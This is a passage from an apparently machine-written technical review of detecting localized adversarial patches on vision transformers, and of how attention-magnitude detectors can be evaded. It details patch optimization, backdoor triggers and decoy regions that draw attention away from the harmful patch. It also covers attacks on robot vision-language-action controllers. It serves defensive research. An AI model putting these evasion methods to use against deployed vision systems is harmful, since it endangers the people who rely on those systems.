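# Detecting localized adversarial attacks on neural networks with signals other than attention magnitude

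## What the detector has to catch and what it has to report

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "banana". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the network return a wrong label. In a localized adversarial attack, the alteration stays inside one small region, such as a sticker on a table or a block of odd pixels in the corner of an image file. Researchers call the altered region an adversarial patch.

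*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced a localized attack that anyone could print as a sticker. VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was added to the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Vision transformers (ViTs), a newer family of networks that cut an image into squares and process them as a sequence, have the same weakness. They now process the images in most systems that combine pictures with text. Inside a ViT, numbers called attention weights set how much each part of the image contributes to the processing of the other parts. A patch often receives unusually large weights, so several defenses flag or mask whichever region gets the most attention. An attacker can evade these defenses with a decoy, a region that draws the attention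 while a different region causes the error. Researchers are therefore interested in other signals, which are numbers computed from the image or the network that should be higher under attack.

### What counts as a localized attack

Write x for the original image, p for the patch, and M for a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

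where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the patch replaces the pixel completely. If y is the true label and f the classifier, the attack succeeds when f(x′) differs from y. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a label that the attacker picked beforehand.

The attacker may use any pixel values inside the mask that an image can hold. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) also tested values outside that range, placing reusable patches in the bottom right corner of 100 unseen images. Patches with valid values stopped the network from predicting the correct label in 78.9% of attempts, and patches with unlimited values did so in every attempt.

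Unlike a patch, the older and better-studied kind of adversarial example may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε, typically a few brightness levels out of 255, so that a person notices nothing. Such an attack has no location for a detector to find. Some attacks fall between the two kinds. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) adds noise to the pixels inside a mask, where a patch would replace them, and aims to keep the noise hard to see. That attack is local, but it does not set pixels freely to any value as a patch does, so a detector's good results against patches are weak evidence that it would catch this attack.

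Backdoor triggers are easier to confuse with adversarial patches, because the two can look identical in a photograph. A patch works on a network that nobody has tampered with, but a backdoor has to be planted in the network first. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes two ways to do this before deployment: adding marked images to the training data, or modifying selected weights directly. The network then returns the attacker's label whenever the mark appears. Triggers need not be local either. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its backdoor detector on triggers that sit in one spot and on a "blended" trigger, a faint pattern laid over the whole image. One of the attacks in those tests, BadViT, optimizes its trigger to concentrate attention on itself. A detector that does well against BadViT has been shown to work on a tampered model with a conspicuous trigger,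 but it still needs to be tested on patches.

### The usual threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, organizes its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by these three properties and by the stage of the system's life when the attack happens. Patch attacks happen at test time, after training has finished, but the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and abilities vary considerably between papers.

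The detector first has to handle a wide range of patch sizes. Karmon and colleagues used a square of 42 by 42 pixels in a 299-by-299 image, about 2% of the area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) also used a 2% square as its main ImageNet case, and *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives 5% as an example of the upper limit. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger patches, which were meant for clothing and covered 30–60% of the image. A detector that assumes the attack is small is of little use against those.

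The defender usually knows roughly how big the patch may be but not where it is. *CertMask* (2025) assumes a rectangle of known size at an arbitrary position, whereas *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) assumes only that the patch is much smaller than the image. Being able to choose the position helps an attacker a lot. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) slid patches across a grid of positions and measured the share of images for which at least one position caused an error. For a patch aimed at the label "guitar", that share was 94% at 50 by 50 pixels and 71% at 10 by 10, which would be about 0.2% of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image. These figures assume the attacker can search for the best position on each image.

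The standard assumption about the attacker's knowledge is white-box access, which means the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. If the attacker also knows the defense and designs the patch around it, the attack is adaptive. White-box access can be realistic because many systems contain a public image encoder. *TAPDreamer* (2026), which attacks robot controllers, needs white-box access only to that encoder, plus a few public demonstration images. In the black-box case, the attacker cannot inspect the target. Brown and colleagues simulated this by training one patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth. To fool the fifth network reliably, they needed a considerably larger patch than attacks on a single known image and position need.

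The last choice is between digital and printed patches. A digital attacker writes pixel values straight into the image. A printed patch has to go through a printer, a camera and whatever light there is, so its designer optimizes it for the average case:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\,\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to patch p and pastes the result into image x at location l. The label the attacker wants is ŷ. Cools and colleagues added artificial fabric creases to the list of transformations. Digital patches can be far more fragile. When Karmon and colleagues tailored noise to one image and one position, shifting it by one pixel restored the original label. Some defenses rely on patches being reusable. SentiNet, for example, pastes a suspicious region onto other images and counts the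 errors. Such defenses may therefore catch a printed sticker but miss a digital patch made for one image.

### From image squares to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the design that most vision transformers follow. The network cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² squares with sides of P pixels. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The literature also calls these squares "patches", the same word it uses for the attacker's patch. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. The network also puts an extra token at the front, called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any square. After the last layer, the classifier predicts the label from the class token alone.

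A patch covering 1 to 3% of the image overlaps very few of the 196 tokens. The number depends on where the patch falls on the grid, as this arithmetic for square patches shows.

| Side of patch (pixels) | Share of image | Area in squares | Fewest tokens touched | Most tokens touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 22 | 1.0% | 1.9 | 4 | 9 |
| 32 | 2.0% | 4.0 | 4 | 9 |
| 39 | 3.0% | 5.9 | 9 | 16 |

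A 2% patch that lines up with the token grid fills four tokens completely. If the patch shifts a few pixels horizontally and vertically, it touches nine tokens, most of them only partly. A detector that works token by token should handle both cases, but a test with grid-aligned patches covers only the first.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" size, and they exchange information by attention. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who wrote it for machine translation. Learned matrices turn each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stack them as the rows of Q, K and V, and let d be the length of a key. The result is

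$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Take one token i at a time. Its query forms a dot product with every key, the division by √d keeps these scores from growing too large, and the softmax function converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. Call the weight from token i to token j aᵢⱼ. The output for token i is then a weighted sum of the value vectors:

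$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer adds their combined result to the token's previous vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

A ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and the class token alone assigns 12 × 12 × 196 = 28,224 attention weights to image squares. Measuring "the attention on a region" therefore requires choosing which layers, heads and attending tokens to summarize. Two detectors described as measuring attention magnitude can compute quite different numbers.

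### Two routes to the wrong answer

In the sum above, token j affects token i only through the product aᵢⱼvⱼ. A patch can make that product large by raising the weight, changing the value vector, or both. Suppose one direction in the vector space favours "toaster" over "banana". A patch token with weight 0.5 and a value component of 1 along that direction pushes the class token 0.5 towards "toaster". A weight of 0.05 and a component of 10 give the same push, but the token is ten times fainter on an attention map. Raising the weight, unlike changing the value vector, also shrinks the evidence for the banana, because the weights add up to 1 and the other tokens lose whatever the patch gains.

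A standard patch attack, which optimizes the patch only for a wrong label, changes an attention head's output mainly through the values rather than the attention weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the gradients that an attacker follows. The head's output is a product of weights and values, so its derivative has one term for each. On an ordinary image, in the first six layers of several ViTs, the term for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the term for the values, because the softmax function is nearly flat in the range where trained networks operate. To work through the weights instead, the paper introduces an attack that directly raises the match between the patch's key and all the queries. With patches covering 0.5% of the image, about one token, this attack reduced the accuracy of some ViTs on ImageNet to 0%.

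Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead say that a patch works on a ViT by inflating the attention towards its own token. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A gradient ratio on an unattacked image shows where the optimization starts, but it does not determine what the finished patch looks like. The routes also mix with depth, since a changed value in the first layer changes the tokens from which the second layer computes its queries and keys. Still, the formula does not require a harmful token to have a large weight, and a detector that reads only weights depends on it having one.

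### Alarm, location and repair

"Detecting" a patch can mean flagging that an image contains an attack, locating the patch, or restoring the answer the network would have given without it.

Judging a detector's alarms requires both the true positive rate, the share of attacked images that it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of clean images that it flags. In tests by Huang and colleagues, an older detector called TeCo flagged 99.20% of the images carrying one backdoor trigger, but also 39.52% of the clean ones. Their own detector flagged 100% of the triggered images and 0.17% of the clean ones. Where attacks are rare, most images are clean, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. A rate of 0.17% would produce 17 false alarms per 10,000 clean images, and SentiNet's average true negative rate of 95.36%, measured on other attacks and older networks, would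 produce 464.

The usual measure of location accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted mask and the true patch, divided by the number in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

The measure for repair is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the defended model still classifies correctly. Xiang and colleagues count a label as correct if it is the true one, whereas *Concept-Based Masking* uses the label that the model gave to the clean image, right or wrong. Some defenses come with a proof that no patch within the threat model can change the result for a given test image. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have such a proof. PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image,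 with 83.9% accuracy on clean images.

Many papers report the attack success rate instead, which needs a control because a patch can cause an error simply by covering the object. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) first pastes a plain grey patch in the same place, then counts only the images on which the model still finds the person.

Repair, which means restoring the correct prediction, is the hardest job. An alarm alone leaves the system without a prediction it can use, and an attacker who can trigger alarms at will can shut the system down, which matters in a car with no driver to take over. A defense that restores predictions can also raise an alarm with little extra work. *SpaNN* (2025) turns two such defenses into detectors by checking whether the prediction changes after the defense runs.

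Detecting an attack does not show where it is in the image either. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defense for robots that compares what the camera shows with what the joint sensors report. When the two disagree, the method traces the mismatch to image regions, which include both the patch and the robot's own arm. It then has to use the joint sensor readings to locate and exclude the arm before it can mask anything.

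A detector can flag attacked images reliably without locating the patch. Suppose a 224-pixel photograph of a dog has a 32-by-32 patch in the top left corner, and the classifier labels it "toaster". A detector flags the image but marks a 32-by-32 region on the dog's collar. The alarm is correct, but the IoU is 0, and blanking out the collar leaves the patch in place and the label unchanged. If the detector did the same on 95 of 100 attacked images and flagged 2 of 100 clean ones, it would have a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, but it would not have corrected any predictions.

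A defense can also work when the overlap is low. If the marked region covers the right half of the patch and an equal area of background, the IoU is only one third (512 shared pixels out of 1,536), yet Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that covering half of a patch was enough to stop the attacks they studied. If the detector marks the whole top left quarter of the picture, the IoU drops to 8%, but masking that area removes the entire patch, possibly along with part of the dog. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared the two kinds of score across existing defenses and concluded that accuracy at finding the patch is a poor substitute for measuring whether the model's output recovers.

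## Using attention magnitude as an alarm

The simplest attention-based detector adds up how much attention each image square receives and raises an alarm when one square receives far more than usual. Write $a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ for the weight that token i gives to token j in head h of layer l. The attention magnitude of token j is

$$m_j = \frac{1}{|L|\,|H|\,|I|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{h \in H}\sum_{i \in I} a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

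where the designer chooses the layers L, the heads H and the attending tokens I. An attention matrix has one row for each attending token and one column for each token that receives attention. If I contains every token, m_j is the average of column j. If I contains only the class token, m_j covers only what the class token reads directly. The detector flags the image when the largest m_j exceeds a threshold, and it reports the corresponding square as the location of the patch.

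Such a detector adds little running time because the network already computes these attention weights, and each alarm comes with the location of the suspected patch. Its success depends on how reliably a patch raises the weights in its own column.

### Why a patch can draw attention from the whole image

With equal weights, each of a ViT's 197 tokens would receive about 0.5% of the attention. For one token to receive half of another token's attention while the rest share the remainder equally, its score before the softmax must exceed the other scores by ln 196, or about 5.3. One might expect a patch to do this for only a few attending tokens, since tokens from the sky and from a dog's fur have different queries.

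Lovisotto and colleagues showed why a patch can draw attention from nearly all queries. The queries can form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. A patch that moves its own key towards the queries then becomes the best match for most of them.

They studied the conditions for this with artificial tokens drawn from a normal distribution. The attacker could change one token and had to draw at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. The attacker needed a smaller change as the query and key matrices grew, as the vectors gained dimensions, and as the average input moved away from zero. Trained ViTs tend to meet all three conditions. In the first layer of an untrained ViT-Base, the product of the query and key matrices can multiply a vector's length by at most 0.80. After training, the maximum was 60.96. It was 175.28 in DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture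 but a different training recipe. A modest change to one token can therefore cause a large change in its attention scores.

In *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that patches usually give their token vectors an unusually large norm (length) in the early layers, and that these tokens then attract abnormal amounts of attention.

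The detector looks for the single bright column that an attack of this kind leaves in the attention matrix. Some tokens in ordinary images, called attention sinks, also produce bright columns, so a bright column does not prove an attack.

### What the early attacks showed

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared the effects of natural corruptions and adversarial attacks on squares of an image. They trained a vision transformer, DeiT-small, and a convolutional network of similar size, ResNet50, with identical settings. In one experiment they applied natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen squares. In another they optimized the pixels of a few squares to cause an error. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of images a network misclassifies after the change, out of those both networks classified correctly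 before it.

| Change | Squares changed (of 196) | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Natural corruption | 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial | 4 | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer was more robust to corruption, even of half the image, but a single adversarial square fooled it twice as often. To explain the difference, Gu and colleagues used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers to estimate how much each square contributes to the final class token. In their pictures, corrupted squares received little attention even when they covered the main object, whereas adversarial squares attracted it.

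This is encouraging for a detector because it suggests that a high attention score does not simply indicate a damaged or odd-looking square. But in the examples that introduce the finding, the network correctly classified all the images with corrupted squares and misclassified all those with adversarial squares. The attention could therefore have moved because the prediction changed, whatever caused the change.

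The rollout evidence is also purely visual, and the study's numbers come instead from gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of a label. A single adversarial square on DeiT-small held 2.21% of the total gradient for the wrong label, about four times its share of the image area. On ResNet50 it held 0.55%, close to its share of the area. But the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the square in only 9.63% of cases on DeiT-small, so a detector that picked that pixel would have missed the square more than 90% of the time. A detector based on attention weights might do better, since they are a different quantity from gradients. Still, these figures support only an average tendency, and an alarm has to work on individual images.

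Gu and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts the image into the same kind of squares but has no attention. One adversarial square fooled it 31.36% of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet50. This makes the squares a less likely cause of the weakness, although the two architectures differ in other ways too.

The attack in these experiments optimized the patch only for a wrong label. Patch-Fool (Fu et al., 2022) also targets attention. It selects a square that already receives a lot of attention in the clean image, then optimizes it to receive more from all the other squares. Lovisotto et al. objected that Patch-Fool works on the attention weights after the softmax, where gradients are often tiny. Their attack, Attention-Fool, works on the scores before the softmax. They compared the objectives on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the same kind of optimizer and a single 16×16-pixel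 patch in the top left corner. The table shows robust accuracies, except in the clean column.

| Model | Clean images | Patch-Fool objective | Wrong label only | Wrong label plus class-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 73.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-Base | 85.0% | 17.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 69.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-Base | 82.0% | 52.9% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

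Adding an attention term to the attack's objective made the attack stronger on three of the four models, but patches optimized only for a wrong label still left ViT-Base with 3.1% accuracy. An attacker who expects an alarm based on attention magnitude could therefore drop the attention term and lose very little attack strength.

Researchers disagree about how much attention such a patch draws. The gradients that Lovisotto and colleagues measured suggest that ordinary attacks barely change the attention weights, but Gu and colleagues used an ordinary attack and saw attention move to the patch. Gu and colleagues optimized for 10,000 steps and Lovisotto and colleagues for 250, which may explain part of the difference, since a longer run gives the patch more opportunity to change the weights even if each step changes them only slightly. Neither result is conclusive, because one comes from gradient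 maps of attacked images and the other from gradients on clean images. Anyone building an attention detector should run an ordinary attack on their own model and compare m_j for the patch with the largest m_j in clean images.

In some models, an attack can succeed by misdirecting attention alone. DETR is an object detector that runs a transformer on features from a convolutional network. Lovisotto and colleagues optimized a patch to misdirect attention in DETR's first transformer layer, with no loss term for the model's output. On one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced mean average precision, the standard score for object detection, from 54.41 to 2.05. A patch optimized for the output alone reduced it only to 31.76. An attention alarm has a much better chance of detecting the patch that targets attention.

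### Choosing which layers to read

In *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied patches that attack through attention. These patches cover 1–3% of the image and reduce accuracy to 0%. They found that the patches are active in only a few layers and become "lazy" as attention updates. Their defense, based on this finding, detected more than 95% of the patches.

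The finding matters for the formula at the start of this section because averaging over all layers can hide a patch. Suppose a patch token receives 40% of the attention in two layers of a twelve-layer ViT and the ordinary 0.5% in the other ten. Its average is about 7%, which a prominent object in a clean image might also reach. Taking the maximum over the layers keeps the 40%, but a clean image can then trigger the alarm in any of the twelve layers. If each layer independently produced a false alarm on 1% of clean images, about 11% of clean images would trigger at least one. Using only the layers where patches are active avoids many of these false alarms, but it works only if future attacks are active in the same layers.

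The 95% detection rate applies to attacks designed to manipulate attention, which are the easiest for this kind of signal to detect. It provides little evidence about whether the defense would detect a patch that works through the value vectors, and it does not measure how often the defense raises false alarms on clean images.

### Limiting attention without flagging anything

Some defenses change the attention layer itself. Mu and Wagner (2021) proposed a robust form of self-attention in *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention*. Later work shows that simply smoothing or capping the attention weights can stop one token from dominating, without any need to decide which token is suspicious.

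Gu and colleagues smooth the weights by dividing every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_{ik}/T)}$$

Here z_ij is the usual attention score between tokens i and j. The operation applies to all tokens alike. In the earlier example, the patch token led the other 196 by 5.3 and received half of the attention. With T = 2, its lead shrinks to about 2.6 and its share falls to 6.7%. Smoothing puts no upper limit on the lead, so the attacker can double it to regain the lost share. Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made ViTs more robust at several temperatures and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. It helped very little on Swin, a transformer whose attention is confined to local windows.

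Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, impose an upper limit. They work on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a label to every pixel. With N tokens and a limit c, they replace each score z with

$$z' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z}{1+|z|}+1\right)\ln\!\left((N-1)\,\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

The fraction z/(1+|z|) lies between −1 and 1, so z′ lies between 0 and the logarithm on the right. The softmax gives a token the most weight when its z′ is at the top of that range and all the others are at the bottom. That weight is exactly c, so no token can receive more. Yuan and colleagues chose c = 0.3 after trying values from 0.2 to 0.6. They also drop each attention weight at random with probability 0.5, during both training and use, so that the network sometimes skips the patch.

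The limit applies to each token separately, and a patch usually covers several. With 197 tokens and c = 0.3, the formula still allows four patch tokens to receive up to 64% of the attention together, and nine tokens up to 80%. The patches in these experiments measured 150 by 150 pixels, enough to cover dozens of 16-pixel squares. Presumably, then, only part of the benefit comes from the limit itself, and the rest comes from how the formula compresses all the scores.

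Yuan and colleagues tested the defense against an attacker with a target segmentation that gave each object a wrong label. They measured how closely the model's output matched this target using mean IoU, the average overlap across labels, so a lower score means a better defense. For comparison, they also adapted Gu and colleagues' temperature method to segmentation.

| Model | Defense | Accuracy on clean images (mean IoU) | Match with attacker's target (mean IoU) |
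|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet with DeiT | None | 45.37% | 79.16% |
| | Temperature | 44.14% | 75.09% |
| | Cap and random dropping | 44.65% | 51.70% |
| Segmenter with ViT | None | 49.66% | 70.41% |
| | Temperature | 44.83% | 57.01% |
| | Cap and random dropping | 49.11% | 53.76% |
| Nonlocal with ResNet50 | None | 42.06% | 40.42% |
| | Temperature | 41.94% | 32.02% |
| | Cap and random dropping | 42.04% | 14.59% |

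On another model, SegFormer, capping alone reduced the match from 49.32% to 34.11%, and adding the random dropping brought it to 33.72%, so the cap accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Capping lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on each model in the table. However, it did not stop the attack, and on both transformer models more than half of the original match with the attacker's target remained. Limiting attention weakens these patches considerably, which is evidence that attention helps them, but much of their effect could still come through other routes.

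Yu and colleagues also restrict the attention matrix, based on their finding about large token norms. They report better robustness on ImageNet against white-box patches optimized to work across many images, and satisfactory accuracy on clean images.

As published, smoothing and capping neither raise an alarm nor locate the attack. Comparing the predictions with and without the limit, as SpaNN does for other defenses, would provide an alarm but not a location, and would require a second run.

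### Testing whether attention carries the error

A patch that draws attention might cause the error by drawing it, or it might cause the error through its value vector and draw attention as a side effect. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the attention weights and observing the prediction, but not by looking at attention maps.

In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) made such a change on a ViT trained to recognize handwritten digits, in which they had planted a backdoor with an attack called BadNets. They took 100 images on which the backdoor's trigger worked and set the attention column of one token at a time to zero. Only 3 of the 100 attacks still worked when they zeroed the trigger's columns, compared with an average of 99.3 when they zeroed the other columns one by one. The weights in the trigger's columns averaged 0.71.

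This shows that the attention on the trigger was relevant to the error, and that not every disturbance of the attention matrix would have corrected it. In this model, the region with the most attention also had the most influence.

The experiment shows that the trigger influenced the prediction, and the figure of 0.71 shows that it received attention, but neither shows that the attack needed such a large weight. Zeroing a token's column in every layer stops its value vectors from reaching the prediction, which is close to deleting the square. This would have stopped the attack even if the trigger had worked with a weight of 0.05 and a very large value vector.

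The repair step in AtPatch tests that more directly. In place of a zero, it gives the suspicious column the average weight that the same column has in clean images. It then rescales the other weights in each row so that they add up to 1 again:

$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{1-q_i}{1-a_{ik}} \quad \text{for } j \neq k$$

Here k is the flagged token and q_i is its average weight in row i on clean images. If the trigger had a weight of 0.71 and the clean average is 0.02, the other weights grow by a factor of about 3.4. The trigger stays in the image with its value vector unchanged, and only its excess attention is removed. Across nine combinations of dataset and backdoor attack, this reduced the average attack success rate from 98.83% to 0.46%, so the excess weight was necessary for these triggers to work. Average accuracy on clean images went from 88.92% to 88.85%.

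Two variations of the experiment support that reading. When Weng and colleagues replaced one to three columns at random, a semi-transparent trigger on the digit images still worked 89.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% when AtPatch chose the columns. When they replaced the correct columns but skipped the rescaling, BadNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, worked 22.37% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Without rescaling, the other tokens keep the low weights the trigger forced on them, so the trigger remains relatively strong.

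To choose the columns, AtPatch averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer. A small neural network takes the averaged map and gives each column a probability of being abnormal, and AtPatch replaces columns above 0.1. To create training examples for this network, AtPatch uses a method that reconstructs likely triggers from the model itself, pastes these triggers onto clean images, and labels the columns underneath as abnormal. The detector can therefore learn a column's pattern as well as its size, but it learns from backdoor triggers. Its success is not evidence that a plain threshold on m_j would work as well.

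The detector's false positive rate was 2.0% on a digit model, 5.9% on a clothing model and 8.2% on a CIFAR-10 model. These rates are per attention map, and a model produces one map per layer, so the share of clean images with at least one false alarm may be higher. Weng and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the defense but leave countermeasures to future work.

The experiments don't show whether the result carries over to adversarial patches. The training that planted the trigger may also have created its large attention weight, and a model attacked with a patch has had no such training. If a patch works mainly through the value vectors, returning its attention to the clean average would barely change the prediction. Applying the same repair to ordinary adversarial patches on an untampered ViT would answer the question.

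### Separating the patch's design from its presence

Any object pasted into an image covers part of it and looks out of place. A detector that responds to adversarial patches might be responding only to those effects. The usual control is a patch of the same size in the same position, filled with random pixels.

*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) included this control in an attack on two robot controllers, π0 and π0.5. These vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. The patch covered about 2% of the view from π0's wrist camera. A random patch made π0 fail 3.7% of the simulated tasks it could otherwise complete, but the optimized patch made it fail 99.8%. On π0.5, which needed a larger patch, the figures were 6.5% and 99.3%.

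These results show that the failures come mainly from the patch's particular arrangement of pixels rather than from blocking the view, but they do not show how those pixels cause the failures. Tae and Lee optimized the patch to disturb the first of the ten steps in which the controller works out a movement, and their objective contains no term for attention. A patch could therefore cause a high failure rate whether it draws a great deal of attention or hardly any.

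A test of attention has to measure m_j for both kinds of patch in the same position. If m_j rises for both, the detector is reacting to unusual texture and will also flag harmless stickers. If it rises only for the optimized patch, the signal is related to the attack rather than to texture in general. The rise could still be a side effect, so the test also needs a repair like AtPatch's. The corrupted squares in Gu and colleagues' study are close to a harmless-patch control, but the pictures don't include error rates for a detector.

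Random pixels are also a fairly easy control, because optimized patches often have textures that noise lacks. Tae and Lee's transfer tests suggest a harder control, a patch optimized for a different model. Their 64-pixel patch optimized for π0 looks like an attack, but on π0.5 it caused only 8.9% of tasks to fail, barely more than a random patch of that size. If it drew as much attention from π0.5 as a patch optimized for that model, the detector would be recognizing texture rather than influence on the output. Such a detector might still be useful for warning of an attempted attack, but its score would not reliably identify the region changing the output.

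The test could also use patches of graded strength. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, optimize patches to change the outputs of a robot's image encoder and how well they match the written instruction, again without a term for attention. To retrain the encoder to resist these patches, they start from random noise and use every intermediate version of the patch. Measuring attention across a similar series, from harmless noise to a working attack, would show whether attention rises with the damage, rises before it, or stays flat while the robot begins to fail. In the last case, no threshold on attention magnitude would catch the patch.

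## Checking whether high attention marks the harmful region

Defenses that mask the most attended tokens assume that a token can influence the prediction only if other tokens give it high attention. A patch that changes the label must influence the prediction, so on this assumption the most attended tokens are the patch, and masking them removes the attack.

The claim that a patch must influence the prediction is almost true by definition, because a successful attack changes the label. The exception is a patch that works only by covering the object, since any other sticker placed there would have had the same effect.

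The claim that influence requires high attention has much weaker support. Chattopadhyay and colleagues base their defense on it, but Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary attacks act mainly through the value vectors.

The conclusion would not follow even if both claims were true. They would show that harmful tokens receive high attention, but a masking defense relies on the converse, that tokens with high attention are harmful. The converse is false when a clean image contains a token that naturally receives high attention, or when an attacked image contains a second, harmless region that does.

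### An example with four tokens

Suppose the class token reads from four image tokens in a single attention head. Each image token has an attention weight a and a push c, the amount its value vector moves the score towards the wrong class. The score s is the weighted sum of the pushes, and the network gives the wrong answer when s is above zero. Removing a token means deleting it and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1.

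| Token | Attention | Push towards wrong class | Contribution | Score after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.000 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.050 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 1.06 |

The contributions add up to 0.985, so the answer is wrong. A defense that masks the most attended token removes token 1 and raises the score to 2.31, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. Removing token 2 lowers the score to −0.02 and corrects the answer, although token 2 has less than half the attention of token 1.

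The score after removing token k is

$$s_{-k} = \frac{s - a_k c_k}{1 - a_k}$$

The removal corrects the answer only if the contribution $a_k c_k$ is larger than s. Subtracting s from both sides gives the change in the score:

$$s_{-k} - s = \frac{a_k\,(s - c_k)}{1 - a_k}$$

The score therefore rises whenever the removed token's push is smaller than s. The rise grows with the token's weight, so masking does the most damage when it removes a token with high attention and a small push. AtPatch's gentler repair, which resets a suspicious weight to its clean average, has the same problem here. If that average were 0.02, resetting token 1 would raise the score to 2.27.

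Token 2 can also cause the wrong answer with very little attention. If the other three tokens keep their relative proportions, the answer stays wrong as long as token 2's weight is above about 0.5%, roughly what each token receives in a 197-token ViT when attention is uniform. The exact threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

The formulas are exact for a single attention head. But a ViT has many heads and layers, and removing a token in one layer changes the queries, keys and values in all later ones, so measuring the effect after twelve layers requires running the network.

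### The decoy experiment

In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) attacked trained networks with images containing a harmful patch and a separate decoy. They tested this combination on ImageNet with several ViT architectures and patch attacks. The high attention scores moved away from the region causing the error, and the attack kept "much of" its effectiveness, according to the abstract, which gives no percentage.

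In most earlier studies, the harmful region also received the most attention, so an attention map could not show whether high attention was necessary for the harm or just commonly accompanied it. In this experiment, the highest attention moved to the decoy, but the error largely remained. A defense that masks the few tokens with the highest attention would therefore mask the decoy and leave the harmful patch in place.

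This is compatible with the AtPatch result, in which backdoor triggers stopped working once they lost their excess attention, because a harmful region can need some attention without needing the most. A harmful patch that no longer ranks first may still receive several times the attention of a typical token in a clean image, so a defense that masks more tokens would eventually mask the patch too. However, each extra masked token removes part of the real picture, and an attacker can respond with a larger decoy.

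Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues describe the result as a fundamental limitation of using attention magnitude to indicate which region matters to the attack. That description is fair for locating a patch. It applies less clearly to an alarm that flags whole images, because a decoy that draws attention is itself unusual and may trigger the alarm.

### Bright tokens in clean images

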